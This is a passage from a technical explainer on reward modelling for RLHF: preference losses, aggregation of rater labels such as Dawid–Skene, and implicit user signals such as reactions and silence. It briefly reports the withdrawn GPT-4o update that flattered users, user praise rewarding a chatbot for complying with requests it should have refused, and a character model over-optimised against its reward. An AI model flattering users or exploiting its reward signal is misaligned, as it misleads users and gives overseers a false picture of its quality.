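The margin method favours A, even though it was designed to account for strong preferences, because under this loss no single answer can have a push greater than 1. When the scores are equal, the 40 strong answers have a combined push of 38 towards B, and the 60 slight answers have a combined push of 44 towards A. If the 60 had said "negligibly better", with a margin of 0, their push would have dropped to 30 and B would have won by 0.48. Margins work well for pairs on which raters agree, but they're a poor way to let a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority with slight ones.

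Weights do that, so B wins, as it did on the mean answer. The soft-label result would change with a small shift in the value given to "slightly better". If it were 0.8 instead of 0.75, A and B would tie.

With thresholds, the winner depends on where they are set. They are fitted to the whole dataset, so the budget raters have almost no influence over them. If raters elsewhere often call responses equal, training moves the thresholds outward, so even a slight preference becomes evidence of a substantial lead. The 60 slight answers then count for more and A wins. The tie model gives a high lead for a similar reason. At θ = 5 it predicts many ties, so their absence is a sign that the raters saw a large difference.

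### The dispute over the tie parameter

Liu, Pan and colleagues consider the Rao–Kupper model unnecessary for reward modelling. They argue that a reward model only has to capture the general direction of people's preferences, whereas in football it is useful to predict draws. They also object that θ has to be tuned, and that a five-level scale would need two more such parameters, which would be hard to tune together. They say their soft-label loss handles any number of levels with no extra parameters.

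The objection about tuning is much weaker now, because ordinal regression extends the tie model to many levels and learns its thresholds during training. Soft labels also have extra parameters. The probabilities attached to the labels serve the same purpose as the thresholds, and someone has to choose them. Liu, Pan and colleagues themselves use 0.75 for a slight preference in their proposed instructions and 0.8 in their experiments.

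The remaining disagreement is about what a score should measure. Splitting ties evenly gives exactly the lead that Liu, Ge and Zhu call biased, which was 0.619 in the earlier example. That figure is wrong if the true score follows the Rao–Kupper model, but correct if the score is supposed to reflect the share of people who would pick A when forced to choose.

The experiments don't settle the question, because neither paper tested ties that people had chosen. Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to find pairs of equally good responses in a public dataset of over 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2% of the dataset. The people in the study by Bansal and colleagues, who judged different responses, answered "equal" for 31% of pairs. Liu, Ge and Zhu then trained one small language model with the tie loss and another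 with the ordinary loss, and used one of the labelling models to judge which gave better answers. The tie loss did better as the share of ties in the training data rose, and was clearly better when the data contained only ties. But it was easy to do better in that case, because the model trained with the ordinary loss learned only from pairs whose winner was arbitrary.

They also tested a correction for data without a tie option, which works out the true lead from the underestimated one during training. With a 160-million-parameter model, it raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 53% to 60% at θ = 5. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 56% of decided contests judged by Llama and 54% of those judged by Qwen. These gains are modest, and θ was chosen based on the smaller model's accuracy.

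Liu, Pan and colleagues generated their labels too. They took a strong reward model with 27 billion parameters, made its predictions less extreme, and treated the results as the true shares of people preferring each response. They drew labels with two, three or five levels from these shares, which guaranteed that the labels were right on average. They then trained two small reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a known better response. Most of the benefit came from adding a middle option to the two-level labels, which raised accuracy from 76.7% to 80.2% in one model and from 82.4% to 85.8% in the other. Moving from three levels to five added 0.8 points in the first model and almost nothing in the second.

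In a second experiment, they fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share that were ties.

| Share of ties | Llama, similar data | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, similar data | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |

When trained only on ties, both models did no better than guessing, because giving every response the same score minimises the loss. When ties made up between 25% and 75% of the training pairs, they helped a little on data like the training data and made no consistent difference on RewardBench. These results understate the value of ties to a developer who already has them, because each tie in the experiment replaced a pair with a winner, whereas the developer can add ties to the rest of the data.

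Accuracy also doesn't measure the main benefit of training on ties, which is that the models learn when not to be confident. The researchers measured how well the models' probabilities matched those of the labelling model, using a loss on which always answering 50/50 scores 0.69. Without ties, the Llama model scored 1.04 and the Gemma model 6.48, both worse than always answering 50/50, even though they picked the right winner over 90% of the time. With 25% ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60.

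### Tests on human answers

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared training on ratings with training on preferences, using the same responses for both. Raters had already scored each response in HelpSteer2 on a five-point scale. For the same project, they had also compared pairs of responses on the six-point scale of the later Nvidia form, which leaves out ties so that raters look harder for differences. The researchers excluded from training the 22% of pairs for which opposing answers averaged to zero, and the 10% for which answers were most spread out.

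The models had 70 billion parameters. Those trained to predict ratings scored 92.4% on RewardBench when they predicted all five rated qualities and 93.0% when they predicted only helpfulness. The models trained on preferences scored as follows.

| Loss | Trained from scratch | Starting from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Binarised | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Weighted | 92.7% | 93.7% |

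The best model trained only on ratings and the best trained only on preferences differ by 0.3 points, too little to show that one format is better. Using both helped in all three rows. Weighting beat the other two losses in both columns. The raters' written reasons were less useful. A model that learned to write out a reason before naming the better response scored 88.1%, while a similar one that only named the better response scored 90.0%.

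Afsharrad and colleagues compared more methods on smaller models. They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on its successor, and tested each on two benchmarks, for twelve comparisons in total. Mirrored thresholds had the best average in seven comparisons and shared last place in one. Weights were best in two, and margins, soft labels and the loss with a penalty for every threshold were best in one each. Mirrored thresholds beat soft labels in eleven of the twelve comparisons, which is the closest thing to a test of the tie dispute on human answers.

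Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be luck. A robustness test in the paper, which moved a share of the training labels one step up or down at random, happens to indicate how much. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.8% with 75% of labels moved and 84.6% with all of them moved. The extra noise can hardly have improved the model, so runs probably differ by several points by chance, and many of the gaps between methods are no larger than that.

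On the pairs that each model ranked wrongly, the ordinary model scored the worse response higher by 3.83 on average and the threshold model by 0.50, which the paper describes as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the penalty on thresholds keeps all of the threshold model's scores close together, including those for pairs it ranked correctly. A fair comparison would divide each error by the typical gap between scores in the same model. The fall in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

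Thresholds seem to capture how strong a preference is. On 448 held-out pairs, the threshold model predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one step 73% of the time. The researchers also fitted thresholds to finished models that had used margins, weights or soft labels, and the best of these came within one step only 49% of the time. That is a weak baseline, because about 55% of the pairs in the distribution that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues published for HelpSteer2 are ties or slight preferences, so always answering "equal" would come within one step about 55% of the time. The threshold model's lead over that is about 18 points, smaller than the 24-point lead in the paper's own comparison.

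### Whether a step means the same to every rater

Every method in this section assumes that a label means the same thing to all raters. A weight of 3 applies to anyone who says "much better", and ordinal regression learns a single set of thresholds for everyone. The last column of the hundred-rater table shows that if the 40 simply use stronger words, every method favours A, and the three that favoured B did so because of differences in wording.

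Some evidence suggests that the labels have a stable meaning on average. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that 93% of the strong preferences in their data coincided with a gap of 3 or 4 points between the two responses' helpfulness ratings, and that slight preferences most often coincided with a gap of 1. But these figures combine several raters' answers, so we can't tell from them whether individual raters use the scale the same way. Before any filtering, raters' agreement on direction and strength was only moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

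In their test with moved labels, Afsharrad and colleagues gave each label an equal chance of moving up or down, so the errors largely cancelled out. The test therefore doesn't model raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, although the paper presents it that way. Those raters err in the same direction every time, so collecting more answers from the same person doesn't cancel the errors.

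Suppose two raters both see A as ahead by 1. The first has thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the second has thresholds at half those values. The first says "much better" 18% of the time and the second 44%. Under the weighted loss, the second rater will have more influence on the reward model only because they use strong words more freely. Whole groups of raters can also differ in this way, and adding more people from each group then doesn't correct the imbalance.

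Learning separate thresholds for each rater would correct for differences in how people use the scale, provided that the developer has kept rater identifiers and has enough answers from each person. However, someone who says "much better" on nearly every pair may habitually exaggerate or may care more than other people do, and the developer can't tell which from the labels alone. Separate thresholds would treat both cases as exaggeration and remove the strength of feeling that the form was meant to record.

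## Combining several raters' labels for one item

Developers usually combine several raters' judgments of the same item into one training target. The best method depends on what the raters were judging. If they were checking a fact, such as whether a response adds up a budget correctly, the target should be the right answer, and the developer needs to know which raters to trust. If they were saying which response they like, the target should reflect how opinion splits. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that developers' technical reports often explain such design choices only partly or not at all.

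### Majority votes and averages

A majority vote keeps the most common label. It works well for factual questions if raters make independent mistakes and are right more often than not. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) proves more generally that if raters' average accuracy beats random guessing, adding enough of them makes the vote almost certain to be right.

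Averaging preserves the share of raters who chose each answer, so a 3–2 vote becomes a soft label of 0.6. Using every rater's answer as a separate training example gives the same result, because the losses add up. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) shows that several well-known pipelines reduce detailed answers to two or three options and then implicitly average them.

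Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model may not learn which pairs people disagree on, even when the training data keeps the split in their labels. Two public reward models they tested, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, also favoured one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

### Weighting raters by accuracy

Both methods give every rater the same influence. Suppose three raters check which of two responses is factually correct. The first is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. If the first votes for A and the other two vote for B, the majority label is B.

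If A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand, and the raters make independent mistakes, we can compare how well each possibility explains the votes. If A is correct, the first rater was right and the others were wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is correct, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is correct is therefore

$$\frac{0.144}{0.144 + 0.036} = 0.8$$

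The same result comes from a weighted vote in which a rater with accuracy p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). The first rater's weight is 2.20, and the other two have weights of 0.41 each. Bonald and Combes (2016) prove in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* that no rule makes fewer errors if the accuracies are known. Six of the weaker raters would all have to vote for B to outvote the first. Across many items, the majority of these three raters would be right 79% of the time, less often than the first rater alone, so the developer would do better to ignore the two weaker raters.

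### The Dawid–Skene model

Developers rarely know how accurate their raters are, because measuring accuracy directly requires items with known answers. But agreement between raters also provides evidence about their accuracy. In the example, the first rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, while the other two agree with each other on only 52%.

Bonald and Combes estimate raters' accuracies from how often they agree, for questions with two equally common answers. They define a rater's reliability as twice the accuracy minus one. Doubling two raters' agreement rate and subtracting one gives the product of their reliabilities. Suppose the first rater agrees with each of two others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The products are then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so the square of the first rater's reliability is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64. Taking the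 positive root gives a reliability of 0.8, or an accuracy of 90%. The other two raters each have a reliability of 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2.

This calculation needs a lot of data. With 1,000 shared items, the margin of error on an agreement rate is about three percentage points, which is more than the difference between 52% and the 50% expected from guessing.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents the best-known method for estimating raters' accuracies and the true labels together, originally developed for patient records. The method handles any number of categories and gives each rater a confusion matrix, which lists the chance of each possible answer for each true label. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the matrix can describe a rater who, when A is better, often says "tie" but almost never says "B".

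The method starts with a guess at the true labels, for example from a majority vote. It then alternates between two steps. The first estimates each rater's table, and how common each true label is, as if the current guesses were right. The second uses those estimates to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item:

$$P(T=t \mid \text{votes}) = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}}{\sum_{s} \pi_s \prod_j C^{(j)}_{s,\,y_j}}$$

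Here πₜ is the share of items whose true label is t, yⱼ is rater j's answer, and C⁽ʲ⁾ with subscripts t and yⱼ is the chance that rater j gives that answer when the true label is t. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Each round fits the answers at least as well as the one before, but the method can settle on a local optimum instead of the best solution.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which one label applies to 20% of items and another to 80%. Two of three raters choose the rarer label, but the model gives it a probability of only 11% because the third rater has a better record and the rarer label was less likely to begin with. If both labels had been equally common, the probability would have been 34%.

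The usual procedure works poorly for raters who have given few answers. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, warn that it often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If a rater has never answered "A" on an item whose true label seemed to be B, the model may estimate the probability of that answer as 0. If the rater then answers "A" on another item, the model would rule out B for that item, however many other raters chose it. To prevent this, their software in effect adds eight imaginary answers for each true label to every rater's record, about 60% of them correct. A rater with five correct answers out of five for a given true label then gets an estimated accuracy of about 75% instead of 100%. Another version of the model pulls each rater's estimates towards those of the whole group.

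### Raters who are reliably wrong

A rater who is right only 10% of the time on a two-way question has a weight of −2.20. That rater's vote for B is as strong evidence for A as a vote for A from someone who is right 90% of the time. A rater could be wrong this often because they misread the scale and gave 1 to the best response instead of the worst. Once the model detects this pattern, it can reverse the rater's votes.

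The least useful raters are those whose answers don't depend on the item. Passonneau and Carpenter describe one who gives the first label 90% of the time, whatever the correct label is. If the first label is correct for 90% of items, this rater is right 82% of the time, but the answers contain no information about the correct label, so the model gives them no weight.

Agreement alone can't show which raters are reversed. The three raters in the example would agree with one another equally often if their accuracies were 10%, 40% and 40% and every true label were the opposite. This ambiguity appears in the calculation above because −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. The model therefore needs an assumption, usually that raters are, on average, right more often than wrong. Bonald and Combes prove that this is enough to identify the accuracies in the two-way case, provided at least three raters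 do better or worse than guessing. If most raters have misread the scale, the assumption is false and the model's estimates will be reversed. A few items with known answers would reveal this.

### Whether the model improves the labels

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares the methods in a simulation where every item has a true label and three, five or seven raters. Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. Weighting each rater by a single reliability figure barely helped, and with three raters it gave the same results as the majority vote, probably because the weights depended on how often each rater matched the consensus, and each rater's own vote was a third of that consensus.

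Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 points when no simulated raters were adversarial. The simulation also favoured Dawid–Skene by generating votes much as the model assumes. Real raters may judge code well and poetry badly, and *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that Dawid–Skene often fits real data poorly when skill varies by task. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses a plain majority vote, citing earlier studies in which it beat Dawid–Skene when 10 to 20 fairly good raters labelled each item.

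In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested the model on human preferences from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They reduced each answer to A, B or a tie, estimated the true preference, and dropped the pairs that came out as ties. They also gave less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed. The share of ties was 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, compared with 12% in both when every rater counted equally.

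They then trained two language models with three preference-learning methods on each dataset. Across two automatic benchmarks, their approach gave higher win rates than equal pooling in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. In one typical case, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

The method also removed many contested pairs from training, so these results don't show that it found the better raters. When the researchers kept equal pooling and dropped the pairs raters had said they were least confident about, the Arena-Hard figure rose to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as the method's. Dropping the same number of pairs with the closest votes would be a more direct check.

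The HelpSteer2 results are especially hard to interpret because the public data has no rater identifiers. Huang and colleagues instead treated each answer's position in the list as a separate rater, which gave them six raters for a dataset that roughly 1,000 people had labelled. The estimated reliabilities, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, can therefore hardly measure individual skill. MultiPref has real identifiers, but many of its lowest scores belonged to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

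### When no answer is correct

Dawid–Skene assumes that every item has one true label, so it treats any conflict between accuracy and courtesy as somebody's error.

Suppose 60% of raters put accuracy first, 40% put courtesy first, and each rater follows their own priority 90% of the time. The two priorities favour different responses on some pairs and the same response on the rest. If the model treats the majority's view as the truth, the courtesy raters' apparent accuracy falls as the share of pairs on which the priorities conflict rises.

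| Pairs with a conflict | Apparent accuracy of courtesy raters | Weight of their votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| A quarter | 70% | 0.85 |
| Half | 50% | 0 |
| All | 10% | −2.20 |

If half the pairs involve a conflict, the model gives no weight to 40% of the raters, and if all the pairs do, it counts each vote for the polite response as evidence for the blunt one. Averaging the labels would at least record that 40% of the raters disagreed.

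Huang and colleagues say their "true preference" is a statistical summary and doesn't have to be objectively correct. But the calculation is the same under either interpretation, and raters who consistently disagree with the majority still lose influence.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority votes can also under-represent whole social and demographic groups. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines labels that separate hateful posts from merely offensive ones. It argues that merging raters' labels presents a value judgement as a fact and makes models overconfident on contested posts. The paper calls the extension of this argument to reward models an untested hypothesis, and concedes that a 2–1 split may only mean that one rater misread the post.

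One way to avoid penalising dissent is to compare each rater's answers with their own answers to the same question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes asking the question at different times, in different words and with the options in a different order, then giving less weight to raters whose answers change. Raters who consistently hold a minority view would keep their full influence, but so would raters who consistently misread the scale. Repeating questions also takes up raters' time.

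Kagrecha and colleagues repeated 22 questions in their study and found that raters differed widely in consistency. On a scale from −5 to +5, raters changed their answers by 1.54 points on average, but the average was under half a point for the steadiest rater and over four points for the least steady.

### Predicting how a population would answer

Kagrecha and colleagues tried to predict a whole population's answers from those of a few people, which doesn't require a true label. They used a language model to help write 1,020 questions about social attitudes, including 22 repeats, and 39 people in Thailand answered all of them on an 11-point scale. One question asked how comfortable people felt discussing politics with older and younger relatives at holiday gatherings.

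Two methods used answers from up to 20 raters to predict the distribution of answers from a separate group of 19. The baseline, regularised averaging, mixes the first group's answers with the usual distribution across all questions. Suppose three of five raters answer 0 or lower, the usual share of such answers is 40%, and the usual distribution has a weight of 0.2. The predicted share is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 56%. The other method was a small neural network trained to predict the 19 raters' distribution from the first group's individual answers.

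With five-point answers, the network needed 10 raters to match the baseline with 18, a 44% reduction. With 11-point answers it needed 54% fewer raters than the baseline, but with binary answers it needed 17 to match 18.

This is because averaging ignores most of the information in a detailed answer. To estimate the share of people whose rating is above 0, it counts +1 and +5 the same. But a +5 may suggest that other people are also positive, and so may a +1 from someone who is usually harsh. The network received ratings from the same raters on every question, so it could learn such habits. Binary answers give it much less information to use.

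Reward models mostly need the share of people who prefer each side, rather than the whole distribution. With losses based on that share, the savings fell to 29% on the five-point scale and 36% on the 11-point scale.

Training the network requires scores from extra raters, which offsets some of the saving. In the researchers' example, a developer has 10,000 items and would normally collect 20 scores for each, or 200,000 in total. With a 29% saving, the developer needs only 14 raters per item, or 140,000 scores. Another 20 raters must score 1,000 of the items for training, which adds 20,000 scores. The total is 160,000, a saving of 20%. With these figures, a project with fewer than about 3,300 items would save nothing. Most preference datasets also have far fewer than 20 raters per item. If the network only reduced five raters to four, a project would need 20,000 items to offset the scores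 used for training.

Raters answered only on the 11-point scale. The researchers converted those answers to five-point and binary ones, assigning neutral answers to a binary side at random. This weakens the comparison between scales, because people given only two or five options might answer differently. The study also covers only one set of questions, and every rater answered all of them. In preference datasets, different raters usually label different items, so a network would need more data, and perhaps information about the raters, to handle the many missing answers.

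The researchers didn't train a reward model or a language model. They assumed that equally accurate aggregated labels would produce equally good models, so the 20% saving is an estimate for collecting labels and hasn't been tested for RLHF as a whole.

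## Reactions, clicks and silence: signals that may mean approval or disapproval

Pooling several raters' labels requires several people to answer the same question about the same response, but ordinary users of an AI system rarely answer such questions. They tap an emoji, copy a paragraph, type another message or close the window. This feedback costs little to collect, and there is far more of it than hired raters could supply, but it is often unclear whether it means approval or disapproval.

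### Fixed weights

Facebook ranked posts with a formula that gave each kind of reaction a fixed weight. Starting in 2017, the formula counted every emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes, but Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero (Washington Post, 2021).

Under the first set of weights, 100 angry reactions raised a post as much as 500 likes. The weights treated every emoji reaction as an equally strong point in a post's favour, whoever sent it and whatever the post was about. But someone may press "angry" under a report about a polluted river because they are glad that somebody exposed it, and under an invented story because it is a lie. No single weight is right for both reactions, since a weight of five rewards both posts and a weight of zero ignores both reactions.

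Positive emoji can mislead too. *Emoji Reactions on Telegram* (2025), a study of over 650,000 messages, found that positive reactions dominated even on messages with negative content. A heart under news of a death is probably sympathy, and a reward model that took it as praise for the message would be guessing. (The same emoji can also mean different things in different languages.)

Clicks and reading time have similar problems. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, cite a study of online news in which people clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. In other studies they cite, the time people spent on a page also depended on its topic, length and readability. Older users also clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, so if every click has the same weight, older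 users have more than three times as much influence per recommendation.

### Thumbs and continued conversations

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company still considered a thumbs-down a useful warning, but it believed that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It also believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because the update made several changes at once, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-based reward.

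A thumbs-up probably means that the user liked the answer. But people can like an answer for reasons that a developer doesn't want to reward, which was the problem in this case.

Meta gave such signals a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained 15 versions of a language model to chat in character on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was to make people use the characters more, so the researchers had a strong reason to learn from user behaviour. They trained separate models to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes, react with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write explicit feedback.

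Nie and colleagues found the underlying data noisy even after extensive filtering. The quality of trained annotators' comparisons was easier to control, so they used a Bradley–Terry model trained on those comparisons as the main reward. They used only two of the five predictors, those for continued conversation and thumbs-up, because these performed most reliably. They used these two for rejection sampling, which means generating several responses and keeping the best for the training data. They leave open how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning.

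Choosing among a few responses (rejection sampling) is probably safer than reinforcement learning because it gives the system fewer chances to exploit a predictor's mistakes. If a predictor scores answers too highly when they end with a question, rejection sampling will pick such answers when they come up, but reinforcement learning can train the policy to end every answer that way.

Optimizing too hard caused problems even with the carefully collected comparisons. Version 12 of the model had a win rate above 70% according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but engagement fell when real users tried it. It also used many more emoji. The researchers then aimed for win rates of about 60%, with a limit of 65%, and engagement began rising again.

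### The user's next message

Continuing a conversation is an ambiguous signal because people also write back when an answer was bad. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took 109 conversations from two public collections and labelled each user message after the first as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. Negative feedback included rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and asking for missing information.

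One of the collections, WildChat, comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback. In the LMSYS sample, drawn from a collection where many people were testing models against one another, 43 of 74 did. Positive feedback was rare in both samples, so a reward for keeping the conversation going would often have rewarded an answer that the user was trying to fix. But the researchers define negative feedback broadly. They count "Could you label the y-axis?" as negative, though the user may have been happy with the chart and just thought of an improvement.

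People can tell fairly well whether these messages express approval or disapproval. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations, and their agreement on the three labels was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, chose the correct label only 55% of the time. It missed nearly two-thirds of the messages that contained feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged as feedback contained none. A developer with millions of conversations would have to rely on a model like this, so some of the noise in the training data would come from the labelling rather than the users.

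Praise was also a poor guide to quality. The requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and in LMSYS they were also less clear and specific. The researchers read them and found users praising the system for complying with requests it should have refused. A reward model that treats praise as a sign of quality would learn to reward compliance with such requests.

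Liu, Zhang and Choi then tested whether training on the inferred signs improves a model. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to produce more answers like those that had drawn praise and fewer like those that had drawn complaints. On a benchmark of short questions, Vicuna's score barely changed and Mistral's improved. On WildBench, which has harder requests from real users, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with the WildChat data. Mistral's score hardly changed with the LMSYS data but rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with the WildChat data.

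The researchers also tried using the content of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers that users had complained about, using either the complaint or only the original request, and the small models were trained to imitate the rewrites. Using the complaints in WildChat raised Vicuna's score on the short questions from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest the drops may have occurred because complaints train a model to guess at unstated wishes, which doesn't help with requests that are already precise. Most of the improvement over the untrained models seems to have come from imitating a stronger model, since rewriting randomly chosen answers worked at least as well on WildBench.

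### Why silence is not dislike

Most responses get no reaction. Suppose the user in the household budget example reads that they counted the rent twice, corrects the sheet and closes the window. The answer was what they needed, but nothing in the log shows it. If a developer treats every response that nobody copied as bad, this answer becomes a negative example.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a user was satisfied with a response from whether they were the kind of user who acts on satisfaction, for example by copying the text. The log records a copy only if both are true. Silence can therefore come from a satisfied user who doesn't copy, a dissatisfied user who would have copied a good answer, or a dissatisfied user who wouldn't have copied anything.

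Let p be the estimated chance that a user is satisfied with a response, and t the chance that a satisfied user copies it. The chance of a copy is pt, so the chance of silence is 1 − pt. Of that, p(1 − t) belongs to satisfied users. If nobody copied the response, the chance that the user was satisfied is therefore

$$q = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

Suppose 60% of users are satisfied. The table uses illustrative copying rates to show how much silence should change that estimate for three kinds of conversation.

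| Conversation | Satisfied users who copy | Chance that a silent user was satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 90% | 13% |
| Request for advice | 50% | 43% |
| Casual chat | 5% | 59% |

Silence is strong evidence of dissatisfaction after a factual answer but almost no evidence in a casual chat, so a method that treats all silence alike will misinterpret it in at least one of these cases.

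The training method, called ImplicitRM, uses q as a soft label for each response that nobody copied, and 1 for each response that somebody did:

$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

A second loss of the same form trains the estimate of t. The method alternates between computing q from the current estimates and using q to improve them, much as the Dawid–Skene procedure does. It does not compare two responses, so it uses p in place of the Bradley–Terry score.

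The researchers prove that the loss is right on average if the estimated probabilities of the hidden cases are correct. That is a strong assumption, because the log records only how often people copy. A copying rate of 30% could mean that 60% of users are satisfied and half of those copy, or that 30% are satisfied and all of them copy. The two losses are also symmetric, so swapping the estimates of p and t would fit the log equally well. Separating satisfaction from the habit of copying therefore requires information from outside the losses. In the main experiments, that information may have come from the underlying language model, which was already a trained reward model, although the method also improved on the simple approach with general-purpose models.

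They tested the method on three datasets with explicit ratings. They reduced each rating to satisfied or dissatisfied, then simulated which satisfied users would act. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best earlier method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
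| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from dropping the assumption that silence means dislike, and earlier methods had already dropped it. R² may also make the first row look worse than it is in practice. A model that counts silence as dislike can score every response too low, which R² penalises, and still rank the responses correctly.

The researchers also used the reward models to train a policy to be safer. On a benchmark of harmful requests, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.84 when silence counted as dislike, 0.91 with the best earlier method and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

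These are good results for simulated silence, but the simulation guaranteed that nobody copied an answer they disliked. Real users may copy a bad answer to show a colleague how wrong it is. Wang, Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation but describe it as accidental noise, such as a misclick. If one group of users regularly copies bad answers, counting a copy as approval gets the sign wrong for that group.

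### Learning what feedback means from interaction

ImplicitRM takes the sign of each user action (positive or negative) as known, whereas interaction-grounded learning tries to discover it. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with the example of a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's brain signals. The system acts and receives a signal, but never learns directly whether the action was right. It has to learn a policy for choosing actions together with a decoder, a rule that turns the signal into a reward.

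Maximising the decoded reward alone would fail, because a decoder that calls everything a success gets a perfect score. Xie and colleagues therefore maximise how far the policy beats random actions according to the decoder. If the signal depends only on whether the action was right, this difference equals

$$\big(V(\pi) - V(\text{random})\big) \times \Delta$$

Here V is the true success rate, π is the policy, and Δ is the decoder's average output after a success minus its average output after a failure. The product is also positive when both factors are negative, so a decoder with the sign reversed can give a high score to a policy that always fails.

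Suppose one of ten possible actions is right. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. A policy that is always wrong, with a reversed decoder, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The true solution scores higher because random actions usually fail. With only two possible actions, both solutions score 0.5, so the data cannot distinguish them.

This version assumes that everyone signals success in the same way. Maghakian and colleagues developed a personalised version for recommender systems, where one user may press "skip" out of boredom and another because they have already saved the item. They assume instead that, given how a particular user feels about an item, the user's reaction doesn't depend on which item it is.

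### Predicting the item from the reaction

The personalised method trains a classifier to predict which item the system showed, given the user and the reaction. If a reaction helps identify the item, the user must feel differently about that item than about the others.

Write x for the user, a for the item, y for the reaction and r for the latent reward, which is the satisfaction behind the reaction. Bayes' rule gives

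$$P(a \mid x,y) = \frac{P(a \mid x)\,P(y \mid a,x)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Because the reaction depends on the item only through r, we can split P(y | a, x) into a sum over the possible values of r. Applying Bayes' rule again gives

$$P(a \mid x,y) = \sum_r P(r \mid x,y)\,\frac{P(a \mid x)\,P(r \mid a,x)}{P(r \mid x)}$$

The method now needs two more assumptions. One is that a user's reaction fully reveals r, so that only one term of the sum remains. The other is that the user would be indifferent, with r = 0, to more than half of the items that a random choice would show them. If the reaction was one of indifference, then

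$$P(a \mid x,y) = P(a \mid x)\,\frac{P(r=0 \mid a,x)}{P(r=0 \mid x)} < 2\,P(a \mid x)$$

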